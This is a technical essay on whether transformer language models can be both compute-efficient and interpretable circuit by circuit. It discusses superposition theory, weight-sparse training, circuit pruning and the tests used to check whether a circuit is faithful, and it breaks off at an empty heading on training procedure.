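# Can large models be both compute-efficient and interpretable circuit by circuit?

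## What efficiency and circuit-level interpretability mean, and why they seem to conflict

Compute efficiency and circuit-level interpretability are both matters of degree. An efficient model delivers a lot of capability for each unit of arithmetic it takes to run. A model is interpretable at the level of circuits if a person can trace a single behaviour, such as closing a bracket or choosing the right name, to a small set of internal parts and can understand and check those parts. Whether one large language model can have both properties is an open question. There is a good argument, though not a proof, that what makes models efficient also makes them hard to interpret.

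Interest in circuits comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network rather than what it outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the circuits programme to 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues. Olah's group treated a network as a composition of features (properties of the input that the network represents) joined by algorithms that a person could follow. Other researchers then applied the idea to language models, where it has proved harder to use.

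### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer reads from this list, called the residual stream, and adds to its numbers. At the end, the model converts the list into a score for each possible next token.

A model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The model computes the activations afresh for each input. Almost all the arithmetic consists of multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results.

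Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part. The attention part contains several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies information to the current token from those with the highest weights. The individual numbers a head computes along the way are its channels. The MLP part works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant called the bias, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes the result back to the stream. The function that matters most below is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

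A circuit is the part of such a network that carries out one behaviour, described as nodes and the edges between them. Studies define nodes differently, and the choice greatly affects the node and edge counts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use about the finest unit. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Other studies treat a whole attention head as a node. A head contains many channels and thousands of weights, so a ten-node circuit of heads may be more complex than a hundred-node circuit of neurons.

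The best-known circuit in a language model performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue it with "Mary". To do this, it must somehow register that two names have appeared, that one of them has appeared twice, and that the other one is wanted. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. The task has stayed in use because it is easy to score. The gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong name measures how well it does, and swapping the names produces a matched sentence with the opposite answer.

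Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation. They replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on a different sentence, and see how the model's behaviour changes. The circuit is sufficient for a task if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average, and necessary if the behaviour collapses when only the circuit is ablated. Gao and colleagues run both tests. Faithfulness is the general term for how closely a proposed circuit matches what the full model computes.

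### Ways of making a model cheaper

In an ordinary dense model, where almost all weights are nonzero, each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with a billion weights therefore requires roughly two billion operations per token, plus memory to hold the weights and time to move them. Engineers can reduce these requirements after training with a few standard methods, together called compression. Pruning removes parts of the model, such as single weights or whole attention heads. Quantization keeps all the parts but stores their numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of the bigger one.

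Interpretability researchers also prune models, but for a different purpose. In circuit pruning, they remove everything that one task does not need so that they can see the circuit that remains. That circuit is usually useless as a general model, and successful pruning on one task does not show whether anyone could deploy the result.

"Sparse" causes even more confusion, because it can describe either weights or activations. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons that each read 1,000 channels, which makes a million incoming weights. With weight sparsity, most of those weights are exactly zero. If 10,000 nonzero weights are left (this count is called L0), each neuron has ten incoming connections on average, and they stay the same for every input. With activation sparsity, all million weights may be nonzero, but only, say, 50 neurons produce a nonzero output on a given input, and a different 50 do on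 the next. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) would divide the 1,000 neurons into ten experts of 100 and send each token through one or two of them. The idle experts require no arithmetic for that token, but nearly every weight in the model is nonzero, which is why Gao and colleagues classify MoE models as dense.

These differences affect how hard it is to trace a circuit. Weight sparsity reduces the number of connections to follow from each neuron. Activation sparsity reduces the number of neurons to examine on a particular input, but each of those neurons still has its thousand connections. Expert routing narrows the search to a block, but that block is still densely connected inside.

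### Five features in two dimensions

The main reason to suspect that efficiency and interpretability conflict is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks.

Their opening example has five features and two dimensions. The input is a list of five numbers. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five numbers into two and then recover all five:

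$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

The matrix $W$ compresses five features into two dimensions. Each column is the direction the network gives to one feature. Training minimises the squared error, with errors on some features counting more than errors on others.

When the features are always active, the network represents only the two most important of the five, each in its own dimension, at right angles. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network represents four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

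The arithmetic of the pentagon shows why this is useful. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. Before the ReLU, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the two far features. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without weakening the true one. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the false readings on the neighbours, but it would lower the true feature's reading to 0.69. The network can therefore represent one active feature at a time reasonably well, though at somewhat reduced strength.

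The readings can become badly wrong when two features are active together. If two features that are not neighbours both have value 1, each reads as only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads as 0.62.

If each feature is active 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the other four is active alongside a given feature is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 4%. Two or more features are active together on about one input in a thousand. In exchange for this small, occasional error, the network represents five features instead of two. Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon when features were active 10% of the time. At that rate, a given feature overlaps with at least one other about 34% of the time, yet training still produced the pentagon rather than leaving features out.

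*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the trade exactly for an even smaller case, in which two on-or-off features, each active with probability $p$, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Errors occur only when both features are on and cancel out, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing "off" for the other gives an error of $p$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is fifty times smaller. Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues give their own names as an example, since a language model recognizes some of them even though they presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

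This arrangement makes the network harder to interpret. Neither of the pentagon's two dimensions represents a single feature. If one feature points along the first axis, that axis responds to all five features, with strengths 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic, and a unit that responds to just one concept monosemantic. Someone tracing a circuit through polysemantic neurons has more connections to follow, because each neuron does several unrelated jobs.

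### The argument for a conflict

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from such toy networks that the networks people train in practice are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse networks. In the larger network, every feature would have its own neuron, with a few meaningful connections to others. The dense network fits all this into fewer neurons and works despite the resulting interference. Gao and colleagues start from the same idea, describing a dense model as an approximation of a much larger, untangled one.

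If this picture is right, a network with $n$ neurons in superposition would perform like a monosemantic one with $kn$ neurons, for some $k > 1$. A developer who insists on one concept per neuron would then have to either add neurons or give up features. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks quite easily by adding a penalty on the activations to the training objective, but this raised the loss.

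The same paper points out a weakness in this argument, which is that "neurons aren't the fundamental constraint: flops are" (flops are arithmetic operations). In a standard dense layer, the number of neurons fixes the number of operations, so limiting one limits the other. This isn't true of architectures that skip idle neurons, as MoE models do, so Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in them. The number of extra neurons in the untangled network therefore doesn't determine how much more compute it needs to run.

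Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give a different kind of evidence that large models benefit from superposition. A language model's loss (its average prediction error) is known to fall smoothly as the model grows, and they asked whether superposition could explain this. They used a toy network much like that of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features, and controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights or, with its sign reversed, pushes feature directions up to full length. With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network left out, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss fell in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because when many more directions than dimensions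 crowd into a space of width $m$, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference. At equal width, the networks with more superposition also had lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models and reported a good match, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 (plus or minus 0.04) where the toy network predicts 1. The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues are right to be careful, because the comparison treats individual tokens as the basic features and examines the model's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. Crowding there is almost unavoidable, since tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions. The match doesn't show whether interference also governs the loss in the layers where circuits operate.

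### Computing in superposition

Besides storing features, each layer has to compute new ones from them, and a circuit is a description of that computation. Elhage and colleagues gave a first example by training a network of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were common, each neuron in the trained network responded to a single feature. As the features became rarer, the neurons took on more of them, and when each feature was active one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

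*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how far such sharing can go in principle. In its task, a layer must compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at once. The way that is easy to interpret is to give each pair its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Every neuron then has a clear meaning, but a thousand features require 499,500 neurons.

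The method that needs fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its bias to −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. The average output of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a particular pair then shows whether that pair is on. If both features are on, all of those neurons fire. Otherwise, a few may fire because other pairs in their subsets are on, but the features are sparse, so with enough neurons the average stays below any chosen error. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of $m$. If the inputs are in superposition, the required width is about $\sqrt{m}$ according to the theorem in the body of the paper (the abstract gives a looser $m^{2/3}$). Errors would build up if such layers were stacked directly, so Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with one that reduces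 the errors. A network of width about $m^{2/3}$ can then emulate a sparse logical circuit of width $m$ and nearly any depth, on all but a negligible share of inputs.

The network is very hard to read at the level of neurons. Each AND is spread over many neurons, each neuron contributes to many ANDs, and no small subset of the network computes any one AND.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs to compute $m'$ ANDs. Their proof uses a counting argument about a single architecture whose weights alone determine which ANDs it computes and in which order. There are at least $m'!$ different orders, so the weights need about $m' \log m'$ bits to distinguish them. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the weights form a fixed number of square matrices, the layer needs at least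 about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ such features. Storing features without computing them takes far fewer dimensions, about $\log m'$ for $m'$ features. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that uses about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, so the lower bound is nearly tight. They read the bound as a limit on compression as well, because a pruned, quantized or distilled model that falls below it cannot retain all the functions that the original could express.

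The readable design uses one neuron per AND, each with two nonzero incoming weights. Recording which two inputs feed a neuron takes about $2\log_2 m$ bits, so the whole design takes about $2m'\log_2 m$ bits. When there are at least as many ANDs as inputs, this is the same order of size as Adler and Shavit's minimum. In this setting, then, superposition saves neurons but hardly shortens the network's description. The readable network is much wider, but most of its weights are zero. Which network takes less compute to run depends on whether the hardware can skip those zeros.

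The most recent theoretical result gives actual constants instead of orders of growth. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the directions of the features at random and calculates how many dimensions a stored vector needs for a single layer of threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. The vector needs more dimensions if the expected number of wrong outputs must vanish than if all outputs must be right with high probability, because one unlucky draw can produce many errors at once. With ten features active out of a million, the formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on which of these criteria is used and how well the thresholds are tuned. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit of many active features. Widths of that order are ordinary for language models, but the count covers only the stored vector.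 The layer still has a separate output unit for each of the half a trillion ANDs, which is far too many for any real model.

### How much this proves

None of these results shows that an efficient model has to be unreadable, and the reasons differ in weight.

The least interesting limitation is that the mathematics is asymptotic. Shi and colleagues note that the eighth power of the logarithm in the first construction of Hänni and colleagues comes to about 25 billion for a million features. An allowed error of 0.1 multiplies this by a hundred, and the formula, taken literally, then requires more neurons than the half a trillion of the readable design. Real networks may do much better than the formula, but it does not establish a saving at any size that anyone builds. The assumptions are also narrow, since they require that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and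 colleagues say it is unclear whether a large share of the features in real models is sparse.

A more serious problem is the gap between what weights could do and what training finds. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that illustrates it. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than the simple strategy of handling 50 features and ignoring the rest. That looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had mixed a linear component into the target, and the advantage disappeared once they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean target and found that with the ordinary squared error, the network handles half the features and drops the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them, the network learned a real shared code,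 with each feature spread over 5 to 7 neurons. So even in a toy model, the training objective determines whether features share neurons, and language models train on neither of these objectives.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A trained model computes one particular function, which the bound does not constrain. The model's features might have regularities that a much smaller network, readable or not, could exploit.

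Some polysemanticity might also be removable without making the model larger or slower. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles and then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition and the model saves no neurons. Rotating back gives each feature its own neuron, with no increase in size or compute. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in large models is of this kind. Even true superposition hides features only from someone who looks at single neurons. Someone who knew the features' directions could often recover them from the activations, because the features are sparse. But nobody has a list of these directions for a trained model, and the methods that estimate them take extra compute and introduce errors.

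Hänni and colleagues prove that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable weighted sum of the neurons recovers the AND of any two inputs. A researcher could therefore find a feature in a model's activations that no later layer uses. This makes it harder to read circuits off an existing dense model, because only an intervention, such as ablating the feature and watching the behaviour, can show whether the model uses it.

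### A form of the question that one can test

The theory gives a reason to expect a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, but the size of that trade-off has to be measured. A weak model may well have small circuits simply because it does less, so the comparison must be between equally capable models. Gao and colleagues match models by their loss on the training text, then count the edges each one needs to reach a given accuracy on a task. Efficiency must be measured by the operations, memory and time needed to run the model, because a count of neurons or nonzero weights can make a model look more or less efficient than it is. A circuit's size means little without knowing the unit it is counted in, and nothing if the circuit fails the ablation tests.

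The question is how much compute models of equal capability take to run, and how large and faithful their circuits are. If every reduction in circuit size increases the compute needed, the conflict is real, at least over the range of sizes tried so far. A single model that matches a dense one in capability and in the compute it takes to run, but has much smaller circuits that pass the same tests, would show that the conflict is avoidable at that size.

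## Measuring cost and circuit readability on the same model

Testing whether a model is both efficient and interpretable requires measuring four things on that same model: its capability, the compute it needs, the size of its circuits, and whether it actually uses those circuits. The last matters most because a search for small circuits can find some that the model doesn't use.

### Matching capability

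Researchers usually match models by their pretraining loss on text that neither model has seen. The loss is an average per token, so both models must be tested on the same text and use the same vocabulary. Gao and colleagues trained on Python code with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so their models' losses are not usefully comparable with those of a model trained on English.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simpler pieces and rebuilt the model from them. They then found the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss as the rebuilt version. The fully trained original had a loss of 2.71. A rebuilt version with a loss of 2.72 matched the original after 82% of its training compute, one with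 a loss of 2.84 matched it after 27%, and one with a loss of 2.94 matched it after 12%.

Two models with the same average loss could still be good at different things. Gao and colleagues compared losses token by token and found that those of sparse and dense models correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. Benchmarks are worth adding for larger models, since a skill such as multi-step arithmetic contributes little to the average loss.

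In the same experiments, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. A model could therefore look more interpretable simply because its developer stopped training early.

### Counting the cost

The easiest measure of compute to state is the nominal number of operations per token, about two for each nonzero weight in use. This number reflects the work done only if the hardware skips every zero. Most chips for language models don't, so a model with a tenth of the nonzero weights may run no faster. Throughput is a more useful measure, given in tokens per second on a named chip with a stated number of texts processed at once.

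Training compute is a separate measure from running compute, because a model that takes little compute to run may have taken a great deal to train. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models each require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

Explaining the model also takes compute. Gao and colleagues tune their circuit search separately for every combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, or 256 runs per task and 5,120 for their 20 tasks. They also spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. This is feasible for small models, but every pruning run passes many texts through the model, so the compute needed grows with the model's size. Other methods leave the model dense and train a large dictionary of features to explain it, which moves much of the compute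 from the model to the explanation.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues use 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they use a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest part of the model that still performs well.

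The algorithm gives every node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, which determines an on/off switch $m_i$, called a mask. If $\tau_i$ is above zero, the mask is 1 and the node works as usual. Otherwise the mask is 0, and the node's activation $x_i$ gives way to its mean $\bar{x}_i$ over the pretraining text:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

The same masks apply to every prompt and every token. The algorithm adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

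$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i ,$$

where the sum is the number of nodes left in the circuit and $\lambda$ is the price of a node. The search for good settings starts from $\lambda = 0.0001$. At that price, removing a node pays off if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

Training normally adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. But a tiny change in $\tau_i$ almost never flips the switch, so the computed effect is zero. The algorithm therefore uses a surrogate gradient. It runs the model with the hard switch but adjusts $\tau_i$ using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. This gradient is biased, but it indicates which nodes to favour. The algorithm finds much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect and keeping the top ones.

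After this training, the algorithm searches for the number of nodes at which the circuit reaches a task loss of 0.15. That loss means the right token gets a probability of about 86%, whereas an even guess between two answers has a loss of 0.69. Pruned models often rank the answers correctly but assign them the wrong probabilities, so the researchers also fit a scale and a shift for the final scores. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general. A circuit that consistently scores the right answer only slightly higher can reach a low loss once its scores are multiplied by a large enough number.

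A circuit's size is the number of edges between the nodes that remain. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of the circuit sizes over the 20 tasks (the twentieth root of the product of the 20 edge counts). Halving a circuit's size lowers this mean by the same proportion whether the circuit has ten edges or ten thousand. But the mean can hide a failure. If one circuit becomes a hundred times larger, the mean rises by only 26%. A careful report would therefore also list the size for each task.

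Counting edges also favours sparse models somewhat by construction. Suppose a circuit has ten channels feeding ten neurons. In a dense model, this counts as 100 edges even if most of the weights contribute almost nothing, because the algorithm removes only whole nodes. In a sparse model, most of those connections do not exist. Fewer connections do make a circuit easier to follow, so the advantage is partly real. But a dense model might score better if the search could drop its useless edges, and Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be ideal. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) does this with learned masks on the connections between larger components, and applies the method to models with billions of parameters.

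### Coarser measures

Most work on large models uses bigger units, such as attention heads. One simple measure is how many heads a researcher must ablate, starting with the most important, before performance on a task falls by 80%. A small number suggests that a few heads are responsible for the behaviour. The measure takes little compute and works on any model with attention heads, but it doesn't show how the heads are connected or what each one computes. It also tests only whether the heads are necessary. Ablating a head that the model needs for all text would also hurt performance on the task, so researchers need to check that the same ablation leaves unrelated tasks mostly intact. If the model has backup heads that take over when others are ablated, the number goes up even though the circuit that normally performs the task is small.

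Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also test connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the signal with one from a prompt that doesn't involve the task. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On a task that requires GPT-2 small to complete a year so that it is later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

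Those 68 edges can't be compared with 68 edges in Gao and colleagues' count, because a single edge from a head can represent a 64-by-768 matrix, or about 49,000 weights. Coarse circuits are useful for locating a behaviour and comparing two models of the same design, but they can't show that the computation inside each head is readable.

### Circuits that the model does not use

Jacob Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment and then looked for flaws in it. He trained two-layer models with 0.5 to 1.4 million nonzero weights on simple stories, and used three language tasks. In the first, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". The second is a simplified version of IOI. In the third, the model has to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark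 or a full stop.

The basic result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the margin was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage that sparse models automatically have when edges are counted cannot explain this. He could also read the circuits he examined, but he found problems when he compared them with what the full model does.

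He first gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when", as in "when rita went to the woods, when". No text would teach a model to do this, yet the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but a method that only uncovered circuits already in the model should have found nothing.

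The result is less surprising given that choosing which nodes to keep is itself a way of fitting the task. There are about $2^{290}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000 (an illustrative figure), while the task only requires sorting ten names into two groups. With so many possible choices, a search can find nodes that perform the task together even though they do other things in the full model.

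The other tests showed this happening on real tasks. One pronoun circuit used a single attention head. In the full model, this head attended from the last token mainly to the name. In the circuit it attended equally to all tokens, and it still worked because the only channels left in it responded almost only to names. The circuit had lost the step that finds the name. In an IOI circuit, one node signalled the gender of the first name, but in the full model its value at the last token didn't depend on that name. A node in the question-mark circuit separated questions from statements only after pruning. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would have written a clear but wrong account of the full one.

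The most informative experiment used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a rule that matched the first name's gender worked as well as one that chose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have followed the first rule.

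Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. They used the second rule, which the full model did not rely on. All 77 would count as successes if judged only by loss and size.

### What takes the place of a removed part

The replacement value affects both the size of a circuit and its meaning. Mean ablation removes only what changes from one input to another, whereas zero ablation also removes the average output. If a node outputs nearly the same value on every text, mean ablation treats it as a constant and leaves it out of the circuit, but with zero ablation the node may have to stay in.

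Even so, Drori found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, not larger ones as one might expect, so he used it for all his later tests. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on his post reported generally finding the opposite, that zero ablation gave larger circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. His results therefore count less against Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation, than against choosing whichever method gives the smallest circuit.

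Zeroing can also mislead in simpler settings, because an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero in training and later layers may react oddly when it does. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a case where zeroing one head seemed to show that it drove a feature, but the effect disappeared under mean ablation. Zeroing sometimes works better, though. Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm, ACDC, on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the true circuit is known. ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs.

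A third option is to insert the value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Gao and colleagues found that this made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were incomplete. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so the test cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies it.

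*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the result least, and finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods do. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments vary and shows on three published circuits that the scores depend strongly on them. Even "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless the report states which texts the mean is taken over. An edge count without these details is hard to interpret, and two counts made with different ablations are not comparable.

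Layer normalization can also make a pruned circuit look stronger than it is. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each part of a transformer reads it, and again before the model computes its final scores. Suppose many nodes in the full model together write 5 units in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has size 20. After rescaling to size 1, the signal is 0.25. If a circuit keeps nodes that write only 0.5 units, but pruning shrinks the stream to size 1, the rescaled signal is 0.5. The circuit then looks twice as strong as the full model, even though it writes a tenth of the original signal.

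Drori tested this by freezing the scales, which means dividing the pruned model's activations on each input by the same number the full model uses. In the example, the circuit's signal would drop to 0.025. Circuits at a given loss became much larger, as this explanation predicts, but they did not reliably become more faithful. Circuits from the model with 3,072 channels handled same-gender prompts better than before, while those from the model with 1,024 channels did worse. Drori found the 1,024-channel result surprising. He adds that all 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings, which may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other.

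### Stricter tests

Drori thinks his results show that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that sparse training fails. For him, the next step is to build a faithful algorithm and see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. That seems right, because false circuits would distort the comparison only if they were easier to find in one kind of model than in the other, and his experiments don't settle whether they are. The experiments do show that small size and low task loss are not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful.

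Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a test from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The test involves writing down exactly what each part of a circuit is supposed to represent, then making every replacement that should be harmless if the description is true.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a network works by swapping in activations from other inputs and measuring how much the network's performance drops. For example, a network might receive three numbers and report whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and nothing else matters. If this is right, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7), since 8 and 5 are both above 3. The third number and all the unimportant nodes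 can take their values from any input. Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps at once, working back from the output. Redwood Research prefers values from real inputs to zeros and means because real values keep a node's normal variation and break only its link to the current input.

Causal scrubbing tests the labels as well as the selection of nodes. If a node is labelled "the string opened with a double quote", the circuit should work equally well when the node's value is replaced with its value from any other double-quoted string. The circuits of Gao and colleagues pass this kind of check on only some tasks. They also performed much worse when the nodes outside the circuit were given random values than when those nodes were set to their means. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing still accepts some wrong hypotheses, because it tests which inputs are interchangeable at a node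 and not how the node encodes them.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise. They argue that it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should hurt performance far more often than help. This is plausible for a set of nodes picked without looking at the result, but less convincing for a search over an enormous number of subsets, which is designed to find the rare ones that help. They also check that the circuit is necessary, which rules out circuits made of irrelevant nodes. However, a node can be necessary for a task and still do a different job in the full model than in the circuit.

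In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on decomposing model weights pointed out that the search can leave out nodes the model depends on. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit push the answer by +5 and −5. Removing both changes nothing, so the circuit looks complete, even though removing either one alone would change the answer a great deal. The researcher proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or letting an adversary pick the subset that does the most damage. The adversary must use the same subset for a whole batch of texts, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in single inputs.

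Bushnaq and colleagues built such an adversary into their own method, which breaks weights into pieces and estimates which pieces matter on each input. They measured how far the model's predictions moved when the adversary chose among the supposedly unimportant pieces, using a scale where deleting all the weight matrices scores 67. Although the decomposition was trained to resist this attack, the shift was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for the worst choice, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance would not be desirable, so a useful report has to state how strong the adversary was. In their post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they add that their findings cast some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks.

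Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace influence through added sparse features, to be more faithful than his pruned circuits, because their construction does not directly minimise the task loss. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds that cross-layer transcoders, one of the tools used to build such graphs, can represent a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same outputs. The paper studies them on a small logical problem with a known solution.

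Two other approaches rely less on a single search. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The requirements are that the circuit preserves the behaviour, that the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and that the circuit has no superfluous parts. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* evaluates individual weights over the whole training distribution, which avoids the problem of a part having one role on the chosen task and another elsewhere.

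### A scorecard for two invented models

The following figures are made up. Model A is an ordinary dense model, and model B is one whose developer claims it is both efficient and interpretable. The same team measured both on the same text and chip.

| Measurement | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Nominal operations per token | 2.0 billion | 0.4 billion |
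| Tokens per second | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Training compute, relative to A | 1 | 6 |
| Chip-hours to find the circuits | 500 | 500 |
| Edges per circuit, mean ablation, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 100 |
| Edges for a nonsense task | 3,000 | 130 |
| Circuits that match the full model on new kinds of prompt | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Edges per circuit when it must also pass that test and random replacement | 8,000 | 2,000 |

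Models A and B have the same loss, so the comparison is fair. B's developer could truthfully report that it uses a fifth as many operations as A and that its circuits are twenty times smaller. But on this chip B is less efficient than A, because it runs at a quarter of the speed and took six times as much compute to train.

B's advantage in circuit size is real but smaller than it first looks. A nonsense task takes only 30% more edges in B than a real one, a warning that the search can create circuits as well as find existing ones. More than half of B's circuits also behave differently from the full model on new prompts. Under the stricter requirements, B's circuits are a quarter the size of A's, rather than a twentieth. On these numbers, B is more readable than A at equal capability but costs about four times as much to run. To claim both readability and efficiency in running costs, its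 developer would have to make B run four times faster on the same chip without losing the fourfold advantage in circuit size. Training B would still cost six times as much.

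## Training transformers with most weights at zero

The most direct way to get small circuits is to train a model that has few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw in full on one page. However, these models take far more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and nobody has shown that the approach works at large sizes.

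### The training procedure

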